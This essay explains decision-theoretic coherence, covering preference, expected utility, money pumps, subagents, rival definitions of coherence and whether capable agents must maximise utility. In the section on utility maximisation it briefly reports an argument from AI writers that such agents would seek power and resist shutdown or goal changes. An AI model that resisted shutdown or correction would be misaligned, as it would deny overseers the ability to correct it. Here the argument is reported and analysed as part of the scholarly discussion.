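# Decision-theoretic coherence of agents and of collections of subagents

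## What are strategies, preferences and subagents?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how their beliefs, desires and actions ought to fit together. Philosophers call an agent coherent when these fit together as they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on why people fail to change their behaviour, roughly defines an agent as coherent if it switches to a better strategy once it sees that there is one. The essay suggests that most people would adopt a quicker order for their daily chores if a friend pointed one out. But people also sometimes show akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best: they see clearly that what they are doing makes no sense, and carry on.

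### Goals and strategies

The person with the chores has a goal, such as a free evening, and a way of pursuing it. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others do. *Formalizing strategies*, a set of university lecture slides (Santetti, 2025), defines a strategy in game theory as a "complete contingent plan", which settles what a player will do at every point where a decision could arise. The encyclopedia article *Strategy (game theory)* distinguishes this from a move. In chess, shifting a bishop is a move, while a strategy would fix a reply to every position that could come up. An order of chores becomes a strategy in this sense once it has branches, such as doing the laundry first unless a neighbour has the machine, in which case the dishes come first. Although nobody writes out such a plan for housework, an observer can still speak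 of one, since the person would do something in each of those situations.

The quicker order is better only for somebody who wants the extra time. A person who cleans the kitchen first because she hates cooking in a dirty one may have good reason to ignore her friend. The kind of decision theory at issue here is a way to judge whether people's choices serve their goals, not what those goals should be. "Better by the agent's own standards" therefore means better as measured by whatever the agent cares about, which can include leisure, a clean kitchen or the welfare of strangers.

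### Preference and utility

To write an agent's standards down, theorists start from comparisons between two options. The basic relation is weak preference: the agent considers B at least as good as A. An agent strictly prefers B to A if it considers B at least as good as A but does not consider A at least as good as B. It is indifferent if it considers each at least as good as the other. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take either, and adding a biscuit to one of them settles the matter. (An agent may also fail to rank two options in any of these ways, in which case its preferences are incomplete.)

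Theorists disagree about what a preference is. One view, popular among economists, treats it as a disposition to choose, so someone who reliably picks tea prefers tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. Watching an agent for long enough reveals its preferences on the first view, but only gives evidence about them on the second.

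A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the numbers record nothing but the order, then 1, 2 and 3 do as well as 1, 2 and 900. Weighing risks takes numbers that also measure how far apart the options lie, and Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to get them. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Then look for the lottery between those two cities that the traveller finds exactly as good as a holiday in Bangkok. If that lottery has a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is

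3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the expected utility of the lottery. To find it for any gamble, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Once Bangkok has a utility, the traveller can compare it with other gambles. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so Bangkok is the better choice. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as always picking the option with the highest expected utility. The construction assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility, though whether she has to is contested.

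The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and change none of the traveller's choices. For the same reason, two people's utilities have no common scale. Two travellers may have identical numbers even though one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. This becomes a problem only when they have to travel together.

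An agent doesn't need to think in numbers to have a utility function. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay in defence of expected utility, gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he accepts every purchase that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, refuses every purchase that costs more than $600,000, and gets no offers in between. Any price per life between those two figures, such as $510,000 or $590,000, fits his decisions. He may find pricing a life repugnant and never think of a figure. The price is an observer's summary of what he does, and a utility function can be the same kind of summary.

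### Dominated strategies and the money pump

Some strategies are bad no matter how an agent weighs one thing against another. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that criticizes much of what others have built on this idea, says that strategy B dominates strategy A if A is worse than B in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges, so her strategy was dominated whatever she thinks an orange is worth.

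Dominance is a demanding test, because the quicker order of chores dominates the slower one only if the slower one has no advantage at all. If the slower order takes twenty minutes longer but leaves the pleasant jobs until last, the quicker one may still be better on balance, but it does not dominate.

The best-known way to end up with a dominated strategy is to have circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a slice of mushroom, and she pays a penny to get pineapple instead. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and then the onion with mushroom, also for free, and she accepts both offers. She ends up with mushroom, as she would have without trading, but has one penny less. No utility function describes her preferences, because it would have to assign onion a higher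 number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Donald Davidson and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 1955. If the eater's preference for pineapple is too weak to be worth a penny, the same argument works with some stronger preference. If it seems not to matter whether she or the seller has the coin, what she loses can instead be the time she spends swapping slices. The argument doesn't require her to prefer any particular topping. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and with any of them she would never pay a penny only to end up with the slice she began with.

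A sensible person could arrive at circular preferences through comparisons that are each reasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because it is sweeter. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

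The pizza trades work only on someone who judges each offer in isolation. If the eater knows from the start that all three offers are coming, and that the first refusal ends the trading, she can reason backwards. Once she had onion she would accept the last swap, so accepting the second offer would leave her with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer then lets her buy pineapple for a penny, which she is happy to do. Gustafsson accepts that such foresight defeats the simplest money pump, but he constructs other series of offers that exploit people with foresight too. He also holds that a convincing money pump must let the victim know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

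### Parts that have goals of their own

So far the agent has been one person with one set of preferences. A subagent is a part of a larger system that can itself be described as having and pursuing goals. A company's sales manager fits this description because she has aims, which may conflict with the finance director's, and she will look for another way to achieve them if someone blocks the first. The office printer has a function but no aims, so it is not a subagent.

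A firm is the easiest example. Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Theory of the Firm*, complained that economists treated the firm as a "black box" that maximises profit. Apart from a few tentative attempts, they wrote, economics had no theory of how the conflicting objectives of the people inside are balanced to produce that result. A market is a looser example because it has no director or plan. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on when a group of agents behaves like a single one, argues that an outsider can't pump money out of a market of utility-maximising traders, even though the market has no utility function of its own. Its author began by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have, as he recalls in *Why Not Subagents?*, a sequel that challenges the earlier argument.

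Whether a single mind contains subagents is disputed. Schelling (1980) observed that people sometimes behave "as if they had two selves", one who wants clean lungs and a long life and another who adores tobacco. His evidence was the tricks people play on themselves, such as setting their watches ahead because they are always late. He had also heard of a company dining room that took lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, when food tempts people least, and then served only what had been ordered.

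The weak claim, marked by the words "as if", is that the whole behaves the way it would if it had such parts. The strong claim is that the parts exist as separate mechanisms that a good enough investigation could find. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* leans towards the strong claim. It draws on a model in which different brain systems send competing "bids" to the basal ganglia, a region closely involved in choosing actions, until one action wins. It also quotes Marvin Minsky, who once kept himself awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In Minsky's explanation, the part of his mind responsible for work could not switch off sleep directly, so it used the fantasy to arouse anger, which could hold sleep back. This explanation is a claim about how the mind is wired, and it could be false even if people always behaved as Minsky did.

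Behaviour alone rarely decides between the two claims. A smoker who throws her cigarettes away at night and buys a new packet in the morning acts as two selves would, but also as a single system would if its desire for tobacco rose as the nicotine wore off. Some economists similarly use expected utility to predict choices without supposing that it describes the psychological mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. *Why Subagents?* hypothesises the weak claim, that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. It also predicts something close to the strong claim, though nobody can yet test it, that a scan of a brain's complete wiring would look more like several separate optimisers negotiating than like one.

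The strong claim about the parts is true of firms and markets, because their managers and traders certainly exist. It is less clear whether a firm or market as a whole should count as an agent. The difficulty is reversed for a mind, where we can observe the person but only conjecture that the parts exist.

The first of two puzzles concerns a single agent. The pizza eater does badly by her own standards, and a consistent ranking would fix that, but it is much less obvious what else coherence requires. Perhaps an agent only needs to change course when it notices a better strategy, or perhaps an agent that never wastes anything has to be an expected utility maximiser.

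The other puzzle concerns many agents acting as one. Even if each agent ranks its options consistently, many ways of combining their rankings will give the group an inconsistent ranking. Adding up the agents' utilities doesn't easily solve this, because those utilities have no common scale. Suppose one part of a person wants a free evening and another wants a clean kitchen before anything else, so the quicker order of chores suits the first part and upsets the second. The friend's advice is then better by one part's standards and worse by the other's, and it is unclear which standards are the person's own.

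## What does it mean for an agent to be coherent?

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Kaj Sotala, 2019) gives the revision definition of coherence. Under this definition, a person with a single set of goals is coherent if she switches strategies when she recognises one that serves her goals better than the one she is following.

Coherence concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together, so even a burglar can be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates this from whether the agent ought to have those attitudes.

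The revision definition is unusual because it is about change. Most choice theory describes consistent preferences but not how anyone comes to have them. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2019) calls the reasoning by which mental states change "the blind spot of choice theory". The revision definition partly addresses this gap, but it covers only what the agent does at the end of her reasoning, not how she gets there.

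### Noticing, comparing and switching

Suppose someone has done her chores in a slow order for thirty years, and nobody has ever pointed it out. She meets the standard for coherence because she has never recognised a better strategy and then failed to adopt it, but Sotala uses the chores as an example of incoherent behaviour. Both judgements can be right if Sotala's is about her behaviour, which wastes time, and the other is about her, since she would switch as soon as she learned of a quicker order. Coherence is then a disposition, and watching her do the chores won't show whether she has it.

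An incurious agent can easily meet this standard of coherence. For example, a man who throws away his bank statements unopened meets it as easily as one who reads every line, provided he would act on the information if he read it.

The agent also has to know which strategy is better. A chess player may be certain that a better strategy than hers exists without knowing what it is, so she can't switch to it. Someone who knows of a quicker order for their chores but believes it is slower hasn't recognised it as better either.

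"Better" means better for the goals the agent has now. If a man is saving for a house and a friend finds him an account that pays more interest but locks the money up for five years, he should probably move his savings. But if he has since decided to spend them on a year abroad, he can ignore the friend's suggestion without being incoherent.

An agent whose goals keep changing can make choices that are each acceptable by its goals at the time, but that together leave it worse off by all of those goals. Arif Ahmed's *What rationality is* (2020) discusses a character invented by Derek Parfit who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, but cares about it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. In a version with numbers in place of Ahmed's symbols, the man expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday someone offers to remove 1 unit from Wednesday if he takes 3 more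 on Tuesday. He accepts, so he now expects 8 and 4. On Tuesday morning he is offered the chance to move 2 units from Tuesday to Wednesday. He now cares equally about pain on either day, so he is willing to accept, and he ends up with 6 units on each day instead of 5.

By his preferences on either day, he would have done better to refuse both offers. Ahmed blames the combination of the two days' preferences, not Monday's alone. If the man still ignored Tuesdays when Tuesday came, he would refuse the second offer and avoid this loss. We can't detect the problem by applying the revision definition to one day at a time.

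Switching can also take time and effort. Suppose the quicker order of chores saves five minutes a day, but only if she first spends three hours rearranging the kitchen, and she is moving out in two weeks. She would spend 180 minutes to save 70. A fair comparison includes everything switching requires, so in this case she does better to carry on as she is.

The definition rules out some behaviour only if we can say what the costs of switching are without looking at what the agent did, as we can with the three hours in the kitchen. If we treat every failure to switch as a sign of some hidden cost, no agent can ever violate the definition. Sotala comes close to doing this. He argues that if one part of a mind blocks a change that the other parts favour, the change is not better for the system as a whole, so it is better to stay put. He also thinks that people who can't break a habit often face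 real uncertainty, which is plausible in many cases. For instance, they have enjoyed unhealthy food every time they ate it, but have only read about the harm.

The pizza eater with circular preferences has the opposite trouble, because she switches all the time. If "strategy" just meant the slice in her hand, she would be a model of coherence, and she would still lose her penny. What she needs to compare are complete plans. If her first refusal ends the trading, she has four:

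- refuse at once and keep the mushroom;
- accept once and get pineapple, less a penny;
- accept twice and get onion, less a penny;
- accept three times and get mushroom, less a penny.

Side by side, the last plan is obviously worse than the first, and a coherent agent who sees this will drop it.

Comparing whole plans still doesn't settle which one she should choose. She prefers pineapple less a penny to mushroom, onion less a penny to pineapple less a penny, and mushroom to onion less a penny. Whichever of these three plans she picks, she will recognise a better one, and the revision definition requires her to switch again, so she never settles on a plan. The definition therefore works only if preferences between plans don't form a cycle, or if there is some other way to say which plans are good enough given all the plans available.

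### Would she change it if someone explained?

*Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) describes a test of rationality that Gilboa and his fellow economist David Schmeidler used in 2001. A decision maker sees an analysis of her behaviour that contains no new facts. If she does not wish to change the behaviour, it is rational for her. Someone who regrets a bet because the horse lost may have bet rationally, since the result of the race is a new fact. If she regrets her choices only because a theorist has pointed out that her preferences are circular, they were irrational.

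A person's behaviour can be irrational by Gilboa and Schmeidler's test even though she is coherent by the revision definition. Suppose a theorist shows the pizza eater her four plans and she stops trading. Her trading was irrational by the test because she wanted to change it once she understood it, but she is coherent by the revision definition because she did change it. If she had understood the explanation and wished she were different but carried on trading, her behaviour would be irrational by the test and she would be incoherent by the revision definition.

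Excluding new facts is hard because whether a remark counts as fact or analysis can depend on what the listener already knows. Suppose a friend tells a woman that doing her chores in another order would save twenty minutes. If she already knew how long each job takes, he has only done the arithmetic for her. If he timed the washing machine himself, he has told her something new.

Gilboa stresses that the test makes rationality subjective. The decision maker is the final judge, so the same behaviour may be rational for one person and irrational for another. Applying the test takes a conversation, or at least a way to pose the same decision before and after the explanation, so observing choices is not enough. The test may be hard to apply to organisations, animals and computer programs. It also becomes an empirical question which rules of choice are basic, and the answer might vary with education,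 profession or culture.

Gilboa himself points out an awkward consequence of this. Suppose two people, A and B, fill in a questionnaire, and both give answers that violate an axiom of expected utility. A theorist then explains the axiom to them. A understands it and wants to change her answers, while B doesn't understand it and so sees no reason to change anything. The theorist has to conclude that A was irrational and B was rational.

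Gilboa accepts this because he wants the test to help theorists decide how to respond when people break a rule of decision theory. They can either teach people the rule or rewrite the theory to describe what people do. Teaching is worthwhile if people want to change after hearing the explanation. Otherwise, their behaviour will persist and the theory should account for it. B will presumably give the same answers next year, so for this purpose it makes little difference why he gave them.

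He and several colleagues later added a stricter notion, objective rationality. A decision is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Objective rationality usually leaves many choices open, and people still have to choose. B may be subjectively rational, but nobody has shown that his answers are objectively rational.

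### Choices that frustrate each other

Ahmed adopts the idea that behaviour is irrational if an explanation could change it, but his version doesn't depend on how intelligent the listener is. He argues in *Rational choice* that if an agent's choices could lead her to an outcome she would have rejected at the start, then there is an argument against those choices that she would have to accept by her own standards if she were sufficiently intelligent.

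Suppose a diner chooses restaurant A, which serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, over restaurant B, which serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. At A he orders egg. If someone had offered him all four dishes at once, he would have taken only the salad. His choice of restaurant was therefore a mistake, judged by his own preferences alone, because it kept him from the dish he wanted.

The formal version needs four symbols:

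- C is the agent's choice function. For any set of options S, C(S) contains the options she would be prepared to take from S if she had to take exactly one.
- T is a decision tree, which lays out a sequence of choices. Each choice leads either to further choices or to a final outcome.
- T* is the set of all final outcomes in the tree.
- C*(T) is the set of outcomes she might reach by following C through the tree.

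C is rational if, for every decision tree T,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. So any outcome the agent might end up with must be one she would have accepted if she could have picked from all the outcomes at once. For the diner, C*(T) is {egg} and C(T*) is {salad}, so he fails this condition. Ahmed calls this the stability definition, because nobody can talk an agent who satisfies it out of her choices by appealing to those choices alone.

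In his other main example, a party guest chooses one glass of wine when she can have none, one or two, but takes the larger amount whenever she has only two options. The host offers one glass and, if she accepts, a second. The set of possible outcomes is therefore T* = {0, 1, 2}, and C(T*) = {1}. If she accepts the first glass, she then chooses between one and two, and takes two. If she refuses it, she gets none. C*(T) therefore contains 0, 2 or both, but never 1.

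Suppose the host offers before the party to serve her one glass and no more. The offer adds no outcome that wasn't already available to her, but it is the only way for her to get what she wants. Ahmed proves that for any agent who is irrational in his sense but looks ahead, there is some decision tree in which she would rather have someone bind her to an outcome than rely on her own later choices.

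Ahmed concedes in a note that a person can see that her choices will frustrate her ends and still be disposed to make them, as akratic people are. The stability definition guarantees that she has a reason to change, while the revision definition concerns whether she does.

### Why circular preferences can pass

A shopper choosing between two fruits prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Offered all three, she would accept apples or bananas but not cherries. Suppose she can visit only one of two stalls. The first sells apples and cherries, so she would buy cherries there, which she would reject if offered all three. The second sells bananas and cherries, so she would buy bananas there, which she would accept if offered all three. She should therefore go to the second stall.

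However the sellers divide the three fruits among stalls, at least one stall has bananas. Any fruit she would buy there is one she would also have accepted from the full range, so no sequence of choices will disappoint her if she always picks a stall with bananas.

Suppose another shopper has the same circular preferences between pairs, but would accept only apples from the full range. She will buy cherries at the first stall and bananas at the second, so neither gives her the apples she wanted. Her circular preferences make her incoherent only in combination with what she would accept from the full range.

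Still, the first shopper's choices are odd. She is willing to take a banana from a table with all three fruits, but if someone removes the cherries, she insists on an apple. Her choices break a widely accepted rule that removing other options should never make an acceptable option unacceptable. Ahmed agrees that they are odd but denies that they are irrational, since nobody can show her that she has missed anything she wanted.

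A 1990 puzzle from the philosopher Quinn gives some support to this tolerance. Once a week for a hundred weeks, a man can take $10,000 in exchange for a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. At each step he would rather have the money. If he accepts every time, he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen at the start. On the standard theory his preferences are at fault, though they seem natural. On Ahmed's account he can keep them but must give up the strategy of accepting every week. If, for example, he looks at the whole range and finds every final level of pain acceptable except the highest, he can follow any plan that stops short of it.

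Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works on someone with circular preferences even if they foresee every offer. Suppose Alice starts with A, and she prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. On each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, she can pay a cent to swap A for C, C for B or B for A, depending on what she has. She reasons backwards. On Wednesday she will pay to swap whatever she has. If she accepted on Monday, then accepting on Tuesday would leave her with A less three cents, and refusing would leave her with B less two cents. She prefers A, so she would accept. If she refused on Monday, the same reasoning shows that she would finish with B less two cents. So she accepts on Monday too, and pays three cents in total to end up with A again.

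Ahmed answers that Alice doesn't have to reason like this. Suppose she would accept any of the four possible results except A less three cents. She then refuses on Monday, because only two offers remain after that and she can't lose three cents. She now considers which results are acceptable given everything she could still get, whereas when she reasoned backwards she compared only the two results she expected. Ahmed sees no argument from Alice's own choices for preferring the backward method, especially as it leads to the one result she rejects.

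This rescues Alice, but only because she happens to reject that result. Suppose she would have accepted all four, even though she would keep her three cents if her only options were A with them and A without them. She could then pay three cents for nothing and still satisfy the definition. Ahmed allows for this, since he says an outcome can be worth choosing from a large set even if the agent prefers one of its rivals when choosing between just the two. The stability definition therefore does not rule out every dominated strategy. This is a serious weakness if coherence is supposed to mean wasting nothing, but it matters less if the aim is to find out which arguments could persuade Alice, who can truthfully answer that she was content with the result all along.

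Peter Hammond's stricter condition replaces ⊆ with =, so the agent must be able to reach every outcome she would have accepted, whatever the shape of the decision tree. Ahmed's counterexample is a search committee with three suitable candidates, any of whom it would accept. The rules require it to eliminate one before choosing between the other two, and it always eliminates the one whose name comes last alphabetically. The committee violates Hammond's condition because that candidate has no chance of being appointed. This may be unfair, but the committee only wanted to appoint someone suitable, and it is certain to do so.

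Ahmed's definition becomes more demanding when he extends it to uncertain outcomes. Suppose a host tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the guest gets a present, and if it lands tails, she chooses between tea and coffee. The present is a book in one version of the game and a plant in the other. Before the toss, she wants tea on tails if the present is the book, but coffee on tails if it is the plant. Once the coin has landed tails, there is no present, so she faces the same choice in both versions. Whichever drink she takes, in one of the versions it is not what she wanted beforehand, so she is irrational under Ahmed's definition.

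She violates a condition close to one of the axioms of expected utility. Ahmed finds it odd that his definition requires a condition so far from obvious when it apparently doesn't require preferences to be free of cycles. The argument assumes that the choice after tails is the same in both versions, which someone who cares about the present she might have won could deny.

### Values that agree with each other

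In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, explains coherence using caches, which are stores of results that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to work them out again. Suppose a program stores the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, and three neighbouring entries read 3, 5 and 11. We can tell that an entry is wrong without looking at any others, because 3 + 5 is 8. A cache is coherent if its small parts are all related to each other as they should be.

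To apply this to an agent, Wentworth invents a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn she can do one of the following:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take her below 0 or above 99 leaves her number unchanged. She earns points only for the last number. The value of a number at a given turn is the best final score she can still reach from it.

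From 23 she can go to 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value of 23 must equal the highest value that any of those four numbers has on the next turn. Suppose the final number is the score and she has two turns left. With one turn left, 23 is worth 70, 25 is worth 76, 22 is worth 24 and 70 is worth 72. So with two turns left 23 is worth 76, and she should move to 25. A player who took the biggest number available would go to 70 and finish on 72. If the store gave 23 a value of 80 with two turns left, we could detect the mistake from that entry and the four values with one turn left.

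If all the values agree in this way, and the values at the end match the actual scores, then always choosing the next number with the highest value guarantees the best possible final score. The condition that links one turn to the next doesn't depend on the scores, so an observer can check an agent's values for coherence without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If the values fail the check, the agent isn't maximising any utility function over final outcomes.

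Many agents have no such store, so Wentworth also asks whether a coherent set of values could explain an agent's choices. Suppose a system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. As with the three pizza toppings, no coherent values explain these choices, unless the system values all three foods equally and chooses between them arbitrarily.

Ahmed's shopper has exactly this kind of preferences, and he counts her as rational. The disagreement is over whether an option has a fixed value. In Wentworth's scheme, a carrot has one value at a given time, whatever else is available. Ahmed lets what the shopper would accept depend on the whole menu, so there may be no single number for how good a banana is to her.

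Wentworth's condition applies to agents that care only about how things end up. If an agent may also care about the route, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a high score to exactly what the agent does and a low score to everything else, so even a rock counts as coherent. One reader objected that this overlooks agents that care about both the outcome and the route. Bob may want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act honourably at every step. His concern for honour could make him fail a test based only on his final bank balance, even though his goals seem compatible.

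Wentworth doesn't work out what happens when values agree only approximately. A comment on *Agency and Coherence*, an essay on why evolution might favour organisms whose reflexes never undo each other's work, suggests that some disagreement can be worthwhile. Suppose one agent never slips and takes 1 unit of time per step, while another slips on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. The commenter calculates that the careless agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps. The figure makes sense if a single slip loses the race, because the chance of completing 68 steps without one is 0.99⁶⁸, which is just over a half, and the chance for 69 steps is just under a half. In longer tasks, the careful agent is more likely to win.

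The pizza eater who corrects her mistake as soon as someone explains it meets the revision definition. However, her earlier trading fails Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, and the values behind that trading fail Wentworth's. Whether she was rational by Ahmed's definition depends on what she would have accepted from the full menu.

| Definition | What it demands | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala's revision definition | Switching to a strategy on recognising that it serves one's present goals better | Never noticing the better strategy; changing one's goals; staying put when switching costs more than it gains |
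| Gilboa and Schmeidler's test | No wish to change one's behaviour after an analysis that adds no new facts | Anything the decision maker stands by, even if she has misunderstood the analysis |
| Ahmed's stability definition | Never reaching, through one's own choices, an outcome one would have rejected from the full range | Some circular preferences; choices that depend on what else is on the menu; some dominated strategies |
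| Wentworth's definition in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* | Giving each state the value of the best state reachable from it in one step | Any goal that concerns only how things end up |

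## Must a coherent agent maximise a utility function?

Many writers on advanced AI have held that an agent that never wastes anything must be an expected utility maximiser. Their argument has two premises:

1. An agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not pursue dominated strategies.

If both are true, sufficiently capable agents maximise expected utility.

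The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro seems to have been the first to make this argument about AI, in 2007. He claimed to derive expected utility from the assumption that an agent has no "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky later defended the idea in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The argument was attractive because it might let people predict something about a machine without knowing its design. Those who accept it often add that an expected utility maximiser is likely to acquire power and resources, and to resist anyone who tries to shut it down or change its goals.

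In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo quotes Yudkowsky's own summary. Yudkowsky expects strong and general optimisation to remove dominated behaviour wherever a better alternative takes little computation to find. He concludes that, other things being equal, we should not expect to be able to name in advance any mistake of this kind that the machine will make, though it might still make mistakes too subtle for us to predict.

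### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a sure thing counts as a lottery with one possible result. Expected utility describes an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms. For each axiom, *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of someone who violates it.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent considers X at least as good as Y or Y at least as good as X. Someone violates it if she has no preference between an apple and an orange but is not indifferent between them either.

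Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Suppose the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar now cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, so transitivity requires one lump to be at least as good to her as three. But she prefers three to one, so she violates transitivity even though she has no cycle of strict preferences like the pizza eater's.

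Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves a preference as it was. If the agent prefers X to Y, then for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1 she must prefer

pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. If she had only a two-in-three chance of receiving the option she chose from the first pair, the certain million would become a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the other option would become a 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 chance of $3 million. These are the options in the second pair, so she has reversed her preference.

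Continuity requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z must be better than Y, and another must be worse. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to death, violates this axiom if she would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

### What the theorems prove

Neither the axioms nor the theorem mentions dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) objects that the same is true of most of the results people cite for the first premise. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, also derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences, but it starts from axioms about preference. Dutch book arguments do show that a set of bets can guarantee that someone loses money, but the fault they identify is in her degrees of belief,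 which could be flawless even if she were unable to compare an apple with an orange.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a coherent agent must maximise expected utility. A policy specifies what an agent does given what she observes. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have such preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

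One critic answered Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price she would pay to move between any two possible worlds, which is negative if someone would have to pay her. If she would pay $3 to move from world A to world B, and $2 to move from B to C, she must demand at least $5 to move from C back to A. Otherwise she could go round in a circle and end up poorer. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. The critic replied that nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in English. By the end, he and Thornley agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

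*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests the first premise by restating it as a precise conjecture about games and looking for a counterexample. In the game it describes, a player can pass or name a whole number. She loses if she names the number hidden from her and wins if she names any other. Losing could mean death, and winning could mean a cookie. Passing is not a dominated strategy, because any number she names might be the hidden one.

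But passing doesn't maximise expected utility either, whatever probabilities and utilities we give her. Let g be the difference in utility between winning and passing, and l the difference between passing and losing. Naming a number that has probability p of being the hidden one is better than passing if

(1 − p)g > pl, or equivalently p < g/(g + l).

If death is a million times as bad as the cookie is good, p has to be below 1 in 1,000,001. There are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number is less likely than that, and an expected utility maximiser would name it.

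A reader objected that someone who refuses every good bet because she might lose is surely doing something wrong. The author replied that calling the odds good presupposes the probabilities and utilities that the conjecture was supposed to establish. A more limited objection is that the example depends on having infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten, all equally likely, passing would maximise expected utility whenever l was more than nine times g. The author leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

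### Two ways of having no preference

Thornley argues that a person who prefers neither of two options may have a preferential gap between them instead of being indifferent, in which case her preferences are incomplete. Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument because she will still take one option if she has to choose, and a lack of preference can look like indifference.

An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither to the other and slightly improving one doesn't change that. For example, a collector may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help her decide. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take whichever comes with a biscuit.

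We can't represent the gap by giving the egg and the album the same utility, because we would also have to give the album the same utility as the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, although she prefers it with the dollar. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point about someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

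The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and reverses that preference if the chances are swapped, but is unwilling to say at exactly what odds the preference changes. The traveller who had to find a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok might also be unwilling to name one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires completeness. Groups can also have incomplete preferences, for instance when every member has a veto.

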